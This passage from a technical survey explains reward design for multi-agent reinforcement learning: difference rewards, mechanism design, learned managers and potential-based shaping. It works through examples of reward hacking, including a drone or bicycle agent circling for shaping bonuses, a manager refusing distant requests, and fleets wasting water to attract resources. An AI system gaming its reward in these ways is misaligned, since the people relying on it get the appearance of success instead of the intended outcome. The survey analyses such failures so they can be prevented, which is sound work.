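| Mixed, attached links | 60%, 0.77 | 50%, 0.64 | 50%, 0.72 |
| Mixed, reachable links | 80%, 0.75 | 90%, 0.68 | 30%, 0.73 |
| Fading, attached links | 70%, 0.70 | 70%, 0.67 | 60%, 0.73 |
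| Fading, reachable links | 90%, 0.73 | 90%, 0.73 | 50%, 0.65 |

The team reward converged least often in all three networks, and each mixed reward converged more often than either of its parts. The utilisation figures are less clear. In the moderate network, for instance, the broader local reward had the lowest utilisation without being mixed with the team reward. A gap of ten percentage points is also only one run, and Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They didn't test a difference reward, so the results don't show whether it would have outperformed the mixtures.

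When runs with the narrower local reward didn't converge on the simple network, the busiest or least busy link was usually one of two that the reward left out. The nearest learning router could send traffic over those links but wasn't attached to them. The broader local reward included them, which made it closer to factored but less learnable.

Adding the team reward to a local reward doesn't make the sum factored. Suppose a router cuts the utilisation of its own busiest link from 0.7 to 0.5 by diverting traffic, and this raises the busiest link elsewhere from 0.8 to 0.9. The local reward rises by 0.2 and the team reward falls by 0.1, so the sum rewards the router for making the network worse. Fading out the local reward avoids this by the end of training, when only the team reward remains. However, Mao and colleagues' learning algorithm reused stored experience, and rewards computed with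 an old weight no longer matched the current weight. The results were sensitive to how much experience the algorithm stored and how fast the weight fell, so they recommend the fixed mixture as the easier choice.

### Recent results with robots, aircraft and grids

Some of the clearest recent evidence for difference rewards comes from teams of robots that search or watch an area. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated pursuer drones that had to find and follow two intruders over a square 50 metres wide. The pursuers together scored one point per time step for each intruder within 5 metres of at least one of them. Each pursuer's difference reward was this team score minus the score recounted as if that pursuer had detected nothing, so a pursuer earned a point only for an intruder that no teammate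 had in range.

With two pursuers, the team reward reached 64.9% of the best possible score and the difference reward reached 72.8%. The best possible score came from a planner that knew the intruders' paths in advance. With four pursuers, the team reward reached 80.5% and the difference reward 94.75%. The difference reward's advantage grew with team size, as expected from the noise argument, although four pursuers is still a small team.

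*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied larger teams whose members came and went, which is closer to a system of systems. Its team measures had diminishing returns, so each additional robot watching the same ground added less than the one before. For such measures, the paper proved that difference rewards give an unbiased estimate of how to improve the team's expected score at a given step. In a target-tracking task, difference rewards outperformed a shared reward when both used the same type of neural network. A more elaborate network, trained with difference rewards on up to 12 robots and 12 targets, also worked with up to 48 of each without retraining.

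Liu and colleagues also guarantee that a variant of their method will achieve at least half the best possible score at a given step, apart from an error that shrinks with more updates. The guarantee applies to a procedure that adjusts action probabilities directly, not to the neural networks that performed well in the experiments.

Designers in other fields often write local rewards by hand. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), each small aircraft learns from its own reward, which includes a penalty of −1 for a near mid-air collision. This is reasonable for collisions because both aircraft receive the penalty. It would work less well for delays, since an aircraft that slows down may hold up others without losing any reward itself.

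*Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) divides rewards by role in an industrial microgrid. The production agent earns rewards for profit and for responding to stress on the main grid. One storage agent learns to regulate the power exchanged with the main grid over longer periods, while another smooths it from minute to minute. This division makes credit clearer, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewards are factored. A designer would still have to check whether one agent can improve its own score by leaving a more expensive problem for another.

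If $G$ is the sum of all the local rewards, an agent's reward also stays factored when it receives the sum of only the local rewards its actions affect, because the other terms don't change when it acts. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) follows a related approach, using a graph of which agents depend on one another. The main practical limitation of this approach is that agents have to infer their neighbours from local observations, which is often difficult. The paper also points out that local rewards can be added up to get a team reward but can't be recovered from the total, which is a good reason to log them separately.

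### Computing the counterfactual

The term $G(z_{-i})$ describes something that didn't happen, so the designer has to compute or estimate it. The method that needs the least computation is to take the record of an episode, delete agent $i$'s part and apply the formula for $G$ again, as Valianti and colleagues did. For 100 agents, this takes 101 evaluations of the formula at each step but no extra simulation. Wolpert and Tumer list as a major advantage that the method needs no model of how the system would have behaved without the agent.

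The shortcut can fail when agents react to each other. Suppose a follower drone always goes where a leader goes. Site A is worth 10 but needs two drones, while site B is worth 16 with two drones and 15 with one. Deleting only the leader from the record leaves the follower at the site the leader chose. The leader's difference reward is then $10 - 0 = 10$ at A and $16 - 15 = 1$ at B, so it learns to choose A, although B is better for the team. The reward is no longer factored because the leader's action changes the subtracted term by changing where the follower goes.

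Wolpert and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a version of the bar problem where each leader had two followers. When the payoffs were chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, separate difference rewards drove the group towards its worst result. They fixed this by treating a leader and its followers as one unit and deleting all three together. When software grouped the agents whose choices had been most correlated over the previous weeks, performance quickly rose to the optimum. In the example above, deleting both drones gives a reward of 10 at A and 16 at B, which ranks them correctly.

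The designer can also rerun the simulator without the agent, so that the others can react to its absence. This is more faithful but needs an extra simulation for every agent. If that is impossible, the designer can fit a model that predicts the team reward from the agents' actions and use it to estimate the missing term. *COSAC* (2026) shows that errors in the fitted model carry over into each agent's credit.

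Those errors can be severe in an XOR game, which pays only when two agents choose differently. If both choose at random, neither agent's choice affects the average payoff, so a model that adds up separate contributions gives neither any credit. *COSAC* needed to include pairs of actions in its model to handle such a game.

In some engineering systems, designers can avoid calculating the counterfactual. Yang and Liu use an existing model to calculate an efficient state for the whole system, such as the cheapest way to share electricity demand among generators. During training, each agent receives an extra signal showing whether its action moves the system towards that state. In cloud scheduling with ten agents, this method scored −9.7, while two standard algorithms scored about −29 after training 2.5 times as long. With 1,500 simulated generators, it scored −13.8, compared with −18.5 for the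 control scheme that grid operators normally use.

The method requires a model whose recommended state is actually better for the mission. Yang and Liu also argue that difference rewards retain noise that grows with the number of agents. Whether this is true depends on $G$. In the example with 50 separate pairs, the noise from other pairs cancels completely, but it wouldn't if every drone affected every other. Yang and Liu's experiments didn't include difference rewards, so they don't show how much this noise matters in practice.

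### Choosing the default action

Removing an agent doesn't always make sense. A simulated grid may black out if a large generator vanishes, for example. The designer can instead replace the agent's action with a default action $c_i$:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Any fixed default keeps the reward factored, but Wolpert and Tumer note that the choice of default affects learnability. If the default in the drone example is "go to A" instead of "be absent", a drone that chooses A always gets 0. A drone that chooses B gets 6 if the other drone is at A and −10 if the other drone is at B. The average advantage of A is still 2 points, but these rewards vary more, so each drone needs 64 tries of each site instead of 34.

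A default that depends on the agent's earlier behaviour is riskier. If the default is to keep the generator at its previous output, the reward compares each step with the one before. When demand and the other generators stay constant, the undiscounted rewards over an episode add up to the final value of $G$ minus its starting value. The agent then loses no reward by running badly in between, as long as it finishes well.

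### Flaws that carry over from the system-level measure

A difference reward can remove loopholes that come from rewarding agents for their own activity. For example, the two aircraft that passed a sector back and forth for points would gain nothing from doing so if their difference rewards depended only on the area burned. The designer can also measure how a proposed reward divides credit among agents, as *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) does, and revise it if the wrong agent benefits. All of this assumes that the owners accept $G$ and let the designer set their agents' rewards, and they may not.

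A difference reward can't correct a mistake in $G$. In the wildfire simulator that stops counting burned hectares at the edge of the map, an aircraft that keeps 30 hectares out of the count by letting the fire escape is rewarded as if it had saved them. A badly chosen weight or a missing safety requirement also carries over into each agent's reward. Agents may well find such a loophole sooner than they would with a team reward, because the difference reward makes each agent's effect on $G$ easier to detect.

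## When the designer does not control every system's reward

In acknowledged, collaborative and virtual systems of systems, the designer usually can't install a difference reward in every agent. A council that mainly wants its drones for traffic surveys can ignore any flood reward the designer proposes. The designer then has to write rules that make agents serve the mission while they pursue their owners' goals.

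Those rules can set payments, access to shared resources such as a reservoir or a radio channel, and the information each system receives. With payments, agent $i$ learns to maximise $u_i(a) + t_i(a)$, where $a$ is the joint action, $u_i$ is the reward its owner chose and $t_i$ is the payment, which is negative if the agent is charged. The designer chooses only $t_i$ and may not know $u_i$. Economists call the choice of such rules *mechanism design*.

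### Reward design as mechanism design

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, argues that mechanism design and reward design are the same problem approached from opposite ends. A mechanism designer starts with the behaviour that is wanted and works back to the rules. A reward engineer writes the rules and finds out what behaviour follows. The main terms correspond like this, with the flood drones as an illustration:

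| Mechanism design | Reinforcement learning | Flood drones |
|---|---|---|
| Social choice function | Specification of the desired behaviour | Drones go where pictures are most needed |
| Transfer | Reward term that the designer adds | A fee for each district photographed |
| Report | What an agent declares about itself | A council states how many drones it can spare |
| Incentive compatibility | Reward hacking doesn't pay | A council gains nothing by understating the number |
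| Individual rationality | Taking part is no worse than opting out | No council loses by joining |

Designers can borrow rules that economists have already proved sound, along with proofs that some goals are unattainable. But reward hacking is less like a failure of incentive compatibility than it appears in the table. Incentive-compatible rules remove one class of loophole, in which an agent gains by misrepresenting what it wants or can do. They still serve whatever objective the designer wrote into them, so they can reward honest agents for doing the wrong thing. They also don't stop an agent from exploiting a simulator that loses track of fire at the edge of the map.

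### Three properties to check

Rules are *incentive compatible*, in the strongest sense, if honesty is each agent's best policy whatever the others report. Suppose two firefighting fleets bid for the next filling slot at a reservoir, and the higher bidder gets the slot but pays the other's bid. One fleet values the slot at 10 and its rival bids 7. If the fleet bids honestly, it wins and gains 3. Bidding 12 would give the same result, and bidding 5 would lose the slot. If the fleet valued the slot at only 5, an honest bid would lose and it would pay nothing, while a bid of 8 would win at a price of 7, losing it 2. Exaggerating never helps because a fleet's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If winners paid their own bids, a fleet that valued the slot at 10 would try to bid just above 7.

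The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea by charging each agent for the harm its presence does to the others. In Garrido-Merchán's example, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second produces the highest total value, 11. The other bidders get 5 in this allocation but could have had 9 without the first bidder, so the first bidder pays 4 and has a net gain of 2. This equals the bidder's difference reward ($11 - 9$), in the version where the items can be reallocated after the agent leaves. Similarly, the second bidder pays 3 and has a net gain of 2.

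The mechanism collects 7 in this example, which someone has to receive. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists budget balance, meaning that expected payments sum to zero, as a common requirement alongside incentive compatibility. A collaborative system may have no central body to hold a surplus, and if an agent's refund depends on its own bid, the agent can again have a reason to misreport.

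Rules are *individually rational* if every agent does at least as well by taking part honestly as by staying out. Suppose a council's drones earn 8 a day from surveys, but would earn only 5 from them if the council joined the flood mission. The council needs a payment of at least 3 a day to join. This condition matters more in a system of systems than in an ordinary team because every constituent system can, by definition, work alone. Compensating agents for joining can also encourage them to lie. If the coordinator pays each council whatever loss it declares, a council that loses 3 has good reason to claim 6.

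The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own action. Suppose 100 delivery drones choose between a detour that always takes 60 minutes and a direct corridor that takes 0.6 minutes for each drone using it. The corridor is never slower than the detour, so all 100 take it and each needs 60 minutes. A planner minimizing total flight time would send 50 each way, so that flights take 30 minutes in the corridor and 60 on the detour, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3.

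A toll can close this gap if it charges each drone in the corridor for the delay it causes the others. With 50 drones in the corridor, that charge is equivalent to about 30 minutes, which makes the corridor and the detour equally attractive at the planner's split. Garrido-Merchán recommends computing the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm. If independently trained drones average 60 minutes, they have learned their task correctly, and a better algorithm won't reduce that average.

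When traffic consists of many small users and delays rise linearly with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3. The same bound applies to the long-run average for "no-regret" learners, which eventually do about as well as if they had made the best single choice throughout. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms have no such no-regret guarantee, so for them the bound is only a guide.

### Managers that learn

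Tolls and auctions require a designer who understands the system well enough to write the formula. Qiliang Chen, Babak Heydari and their colleagues instead train a manager by reinforcement learning. In their original framework, the constituent systems first learn policies for basic skills from local observations. The researchers then freeze those policies and train the manager to decide which resources to provide and when. The manager's reward measures the whole system's performance, but the constituents still choose their own actions. Çetinkaya and colleagues, who reviewed this work, describe it as steering the constituents without commanding them.

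*Resource Governance in Networked Systems via Integrated Variational Autoencoders and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Heydari, 2024) lets the manager choose individual communication links. Chen and Heydari's earlier manager could only connect every system or none. Ten systems have 45 possible links and so about 35 trillion possible networks, too many to consider separately. Chen and Heydari therefore trained a neural network to represent each communication network by a few numbers, and the manager learned to choose those numbers. Its reward was a weighted sum of system performance and a penalty for the links. In a simple simulation of moving particles, the manager achieved a better weighted sum than the baseline methods.

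The constituents were less passive in Chen and Heydari's *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems* (2024). Agents interacted with their neighbours and imitated those who did better, while a manager with limited authority added or removed links. The manager outperformed the baselines. It preserved cooperation by building a well-connected core of cooperators when agents imitated each other little, but when they imitated readily, defection spread quickly and the network thinned into chains. A manager may therefore have less control when constituents adapt quickly, as learning agents might.

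Changing what agents know can strongly affect their behaviour even when their payoffs stay the same. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) had 20 language-model agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. A manager, whose reward was the total score of all the agents, chose how much history each agent saw.

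| Information each agent saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the learned manager | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves, plus its own and its neighbours' overall records | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves, plus both players' overall records | 11% | 4% |

Showing agents their partner's full record reduced average cooperation from 62% to 11%, perhaps because it made them less forgiving. More transparency is therefore not always safer. However, the researchers ran only ten rounds per method and had adjusted the prompts beforehand so that the agents responded sensibly to the information. Adding one sentence to the opening prompt changed the agents from always defecting to cooperating about half the time, so some of the manager's influence may depend on the prompt's wording.

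Çetinkaya and colleagues point out that these experiments took place in abstract settings (grid worlds, social dilemmas and random networks) and didn't connect the manager's decisions to mission outcomes. The experiments show that a manager can learn to steer simple agents, but not that it would improve an outcome such as how soon a flood warning goes out.

### Regulation by a learned reward predictor

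It is often easier to judge how a group behaved than to write a reward for each of its members. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, use such judgements to train a shared reward predictor. A formula scores the whole group after each episode, and a neural network learns to assign rewards to individual observations and actions so that better episodes receive higher totals. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the total predicted rewards for episodes $x$ and $y$, the modelled probability that $x$ is the better episode is

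$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

Each agent then trains on the predicted rewards for its own actions, without seeing the group's score.

The researchers tested this on five agents in the Harvest Game, where apples regrow faster if other apples remain nearby. Agents can also "tag" rivals to remove them from the game temporarily. When the researchers trained the agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, and rewarded them only for the apples they ate, the agents stripped the orchard and never recovered. With the reward predictor, they settled into stable cooperation. The version of the predictor that compared whole episodes learned on its own to give less reward for eating an isolated apple.

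When the group's score measured only efficiency, one version of the method achieved efficiency while equality steadily declined. Multiplying efficiency by equality in the score kept equality high. Other scores combined efficiency with peace (how rarely agents tagged each other) or sustainability (how late in the episode agents were still finding apples). Each combination improved the second measure without reducing efficiency.

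Caftory and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because it covers one game with similar agents and uses exact formulas in place of human judges. The choice of algorithm may explain part of the advantage, since an older algorithm, DQN, eventually learned restraint from the apple reward alone, though it needed much more training. The greater difficulty for a system of systems is that the method replaces every agent's reward. Owners in an acknowledged system might agree to that, but a virtual system has no central manager who could ask them.

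### Comparing the four types in simulation

*Machine Learning for Optimization and Decision Support in Complex System-of-Systems* (Sheikh, 2025) compared the four types of system of systems using simulated healthcare networks. Each network had six learning agents, such as hospitals, clinics and telemedicine services, that decided whether to admit or reject patients. After 1,000 episodes, each agent had accumulated a reward of about 3,500 in the acknowledged system, roughly 2,000 to 2,700 in the collaborative system and about 1,000 in the virtual system. Some agents in the directed system had fallen below −400. The acknowledged system also had the highest efficiency, at over 0.95.

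These results are weak evidence for giving owners more independence. The data were synthetic, and each type had a different mix of agents. More seriously, the dissertation describes the rewards as random numbers between −10 and 10. Rewards drawn that way would average about zero in every system, so they can't explain the large differences. Elsewhere, it describes higher rewards for useful actions, which is hard to reconcile with random rewards. A fair comparison would keep the agents, patients and rewards the same and change only who can give orders to whom.

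### When the manager's reward has a loophole

A learned manager has its own reward, which can be as flawed as any other. Suppose the reward depends on how quickly fleets receive water after the manager accepts their requests. The manager can then improve its score by refusing requests from distant fleets, even if the worst fires are near them. Because a manager influences many systems at once, a loophole in its reward may do more damage than one in a constituent system's reward.

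Constituents can also learn to influence the manager. If the manager sends spare water to the fleet with the emptiest tanks, a fleet may learn to waste water to receive more. Similarly, Caftory and colleagues mention "tax gaming" among the responses of learning agents in the AI Economist, a simulation in which a learned planner set the agents' taxes. Garrido-Merchán describes reward hacking in general as a follower exploiting a leader's badly specified commitment, much as a contractor exploits a badly written contract.

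Chen and Heydari's original framework could not reveal this problem because its constituents stopped learning before the manager started. In practice, owners will keep updating their agents. A useful check is therefore to let the constituents continue learning against the trained manager and measure the deviation gain, which is Hao and colleagues' term for the most one agent can gain by departing from the intended policy.

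The most direct defence is to base the manager's decisions on things a constituent can't manipulate, as the reservoir auction does by setting a price that the winner's bid can't change. The manager could allocate water according to satellite images of the fire instead of tank levels, although it would then be slower to detect that a fleet had run out of water. Where a simple auction or toll fits the problem, it may be better than a learned manager, because learned rules have no exact guarantee.

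Designers can also limit how far the manager moves from a plan that the owners already accept. Garrido-Merchán discusses a penalty of this kind from the training of language models on human feedback. Applied to a manager with policy $\pi$, it would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the manager's reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the accepted plan and KL measures how much the two policies differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps the manager closer to the plan but leaves less room for improvement. The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting it, so owners may also want firm guarantees, such as a minimum share of the water for every fleet.

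Even the choice of the manager's objective can give owners a reason to be dishonest. If they vote on three or more possible objectives, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no deterministic voting rule without payments can simultaneously allow any of them to win, avoid giving one voter total control and make honest voting always the best strategy. A council that cares most about its own districts may therefore vote tactically, and the manager will then pursue an objective that misrepresents what the owners want. Reporting each owner's results separately, alongside the held-out metric for the whole mission, would make this easier to notice.

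## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A reward can describe the mission correctly and still fail in training because the agent almost never earns it. A delivery drone that receives +10 for a delivery and nothing otherwise has no success to learn from until it happens to make one. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, and they call a reward *dense* if it gives feedback at most steps. Designers make a sparse reward denser by adding *shaping rewards*, such as a point for reaching a waypoint, to speed up learning rather than to measure an outcome. Most published reward functions for self-driving cars include shaping rewards.

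### When a sparse reward is too rare

How much an agent needs shaping depends on how often it succeeds at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles, rewarding it only for complete success. The model solved 66.1% of mazes before training and 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

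If the agent sometimes succeeds, a sparse reward may slow training without hurting final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learning to turn a crystal to a target orientation improved more slowly with a sparse reward than with a dense one but performed equally well by the end. *SLOPE* (2026), however, found that hand-written rewards for completing each stage of a task led to much better results than a fully sparse reward.

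Sparse rewards are harder for teams to learn from because there are so many joint actions, as Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann point out in *GOV-REK* (2024). Suppose a mission succeeds only if all five drones do their parts, and each does so by chance in one episode out of ten. The team will then succeed about once in 100,000 episodes.

### The waypoint loop

Suppose the designer helps the delivery drone by adding +1 each time it enters a waypoint on the route. Delivery still earns +10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a drone that flies in and out of the waypoint, entering it every second step, earns

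$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.$$

A drone that passes through the waypoint once and then delivers earns less than 11. The best policy is therefore to circle forever and never deliver. If episodes stop after 200 steps, circling still earns about 43, and the best policy is to circle until the last moment and then deliver. The drone's success rate would look perfect, but every delivery would be as late as the limit allowed.

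Shrinking the bonus works only if it falls below a threshold that depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus has to be less than about 0.2 for delivery to be worth more than circling. At 0.999, endless circling is worth 500 times the bonus, so the threshold falls to about 0.02. A designer who later raises the discount factor can bring the loop back without changing the reward.

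Agents have learned loops like this in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. An agent steering a boat in a racing game later learned a similar loop.

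### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

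Here $\gamma$ must be the agent's own discount factor. The agent generally receives a reward for moving to a more promising state and a penalty of about the same size for moving back.

In the drone example, suppose the waypoint has a potential of 1 and every other place has a potential of 0. Entering the waypoint earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$. Leaving it earns $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. Each trip in and out therefore adds $0.99 - 0.99 = 0$, so the delivery is again the only thing worth pursuing.

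The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, when it leaves. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some domain. Such a reward may be harmless in a particular domain, but the designer has to establish that separately.

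Making a bonus smaller doesn't make it potential-based, because an agent can still collect it repeatedly. With a waypoint bonus of 0.25, the drone's loop would be worth about 12.6, still more than a delivery. Rana and colleagues, who search automatically for extra rewards that help teams learn, nevertheless treat scaling those rewards down as a way to satisfy the potential-based condition.

A good potential approximates the return the agent can still expect from each state. On a grid where each attempted move loses one point and succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen estimates this return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The guarantee holds even if the estimate is wrong, so designers can use sources they don't fully trust. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) guides the potential with a model that interprets images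 and text. The guarantee also means that any loophole in the original reward remains, and a helpful potential may lead the agent to it sooner.

### What happens when the episode ends

When an episode ends, the final potential, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, remains in the total shaped reward, and it can depend on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two ways to finish. One earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 109.9 and 990, so the agent learns to choose the ending that earns nothing. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends removes this problem. That state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

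Grześ applies this rule to time limits as well. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates how much can remain if the designer leaves the potential in place at the limit. With a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the remainder is less than 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps, it could be as much as 60%. (Some training code treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In that case the potential should stay, because the estimate already allows for its later loss.)

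Setting the final potential to zero can create a different problem early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* considers a grid with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 to 0. An agent halfway across the grid has a potential of −0.5. If it steps into the lava, the episode ends, its potential rises to 0 and it receives a shaping reward of +0.5. The best step towards the goal earns only 0.12. Over a whole episode, the total shaping reward is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the task reward still makes success the best outcome. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal may well learn to walk into the lava.

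Adding 1 to every potential except the final zero changes the reward for that step from +0.5 to −0.5. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that if ordinary steps earn nothing and the agent's initial value estimates are zero, every potential should lie between 0 and the reward for reaching the goal. The delivery drone's potentials should therefore lie between 0 and 10, so that a delivery earns a positive reward and a crash earns a negative one.

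### Why a correct potential can still slow learning

The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it quickly. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential, the true optimal value of every state, on a 25-by-25 grid. When the agent's initial value estimates were all zero, it learned quickly. When they were all 1 or all −1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Estimates that start too high make the agent try every action before it sticks with a good one, and estimates that start too low make it repeat whichever poor action it tried first.

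*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem on a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order. The potentials were negative, so an agent that made no progress still earned a small positive reward at each step. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a move that leaves the potential at −10 earns $-9.9 + 10 = 0.1$. When value estimates started at zero, the agent took orders of magnitude longer to learn from this shaped reward than from a plain penalty of −1 per step.

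Positive potentials have the opposite fault of penalising progress that is too slow. If the drone's potential rises from 9 to 9.1 in one step, it earns $0.99 \times 9.1 - 9 = 0.009$. If an engineer halves the simulator's time step, the potential rises only to 9.05 and the drone loses about 0.04 for flying in the right direction. The shaping no longer helps, although the best policy is still the same as under the unshaped reward.

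Designers can also change the potential during training, such as when they learn which states are promising. The shaping rewards still cancel if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. However, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when rewards change, so do the values the algorithm is trying to learn. Algorithms that reuse stored experience need particular care, as Mao and colleagues found with their fading rewards for network routers. One option is to recompute both terms of each stored shaping reward with the current potential.

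### Shaping with several agents

With several agents there is usually no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can increase its return by changing its policy alone. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes agent $i$'s return by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whatever agent $i$ does, so a policy change that didn't increase its return before shaping doesn't increase it afterwards.

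Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result for agents with different potentials. In a system of systems, each owner can therefore shape its own agent's reward without asking the others or revealing the potential. The paper also showed that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some games. *ARMS* (2026) gives a broader condition for domains without randomness. The new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks each agent's possible trajectories in the same order as the old one, whatever the other agents do.

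Preserving the equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe route worth 9, or a risky one on which both agents then have to choose the same action. If they match, they earn 10, and if they don't, they lose 10. Over 100 training runs for each reward, the results were:

| Shaping | What the agents learned |
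|---|---|
| None | The best outcome (10) in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome in 100% of runs |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe route, and never the best outcome |
| Bonuses without the potential-based form, the largest for mismatching | To mismatch and lose 10 |

The agents lost at most one point from the misleading potential because they still ended in an equilibrium of the original game. The ordinary bonus did far more harm because it gave 30 for a mismatch, which more than made up for the loss of 10 and created a new equilibrium. A potential can also create a new equilibrium if the designer forgets to set it to zero at the end. Grześ showed that if this game stops as soon as the agents mismatch, a large enough potential left on that final state makes mismatching an equilibrium.

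Rewarding agents for one another's success isn't potential-based either. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards. With the payoffs from Chen, Ilami and colleagues' experiment, each agent would get 6 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 5 if only one defects, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may want this, but it changes the agents' goals, so their owners would have to agree to it.

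Designers can also combine shaping with difference rewards. Tumer and several co-authors proposed using the difference reward's counterfactual term, the value of the system without the agent, as the potential. An expert then doesn't have to write the potential, and the equilibria stay the same.

### Sparse and dense rewards in cyber defence

The most thorough comparison of sparse and dense rewards in a field close to systems of systems is *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). It uses two simulators in which a learning agent protects a computer network. In Yawning Titan, the attacker enters a chain of 2 to 50 machines and tries to spread. It attacks on 90% of its turns, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in the extended version, place a decoy. MiniCAGE is more complicated, with 13 machines in three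 subnets and 145 possible defensive actions. Its attacker starts among users' machines and moves through the enterprise subnet towards a server that runs the organisation's operations.

The researchers compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, at each step | MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| All-clear (sparse) | +1 if the attacker holds no machines | +1 if the attacker holds no machines and is still in the user subnet |
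| Disaster (sparse) | −1 if the attacker holds every machine | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Combined (sparse) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per-machine (dense) | −1 for each machine the attacker holds | Not tested |
| Complex (dense) | The per-machine penalty plus charges for defensive actions | The simulator's standard reward |

Returns from different rewards aren't comparable, so the researchers needed a separate measure. Counting the attacker's machines at the end of each step wasn't good enough, because both sides act within a step. If the attacker holds two machines, takes a third and loses one to the defender before the step ends, the final count is two and the extra compromise disappears from the record. The *ground-truth score* uses the larger of the two counts:

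$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}})$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised machines during step $t$ and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at the end of the step. In the example, the score is 3. Lower scores are better, and no agent trained on the score, so it served as a held-out metric. It depends on information that only a simulator can supply.

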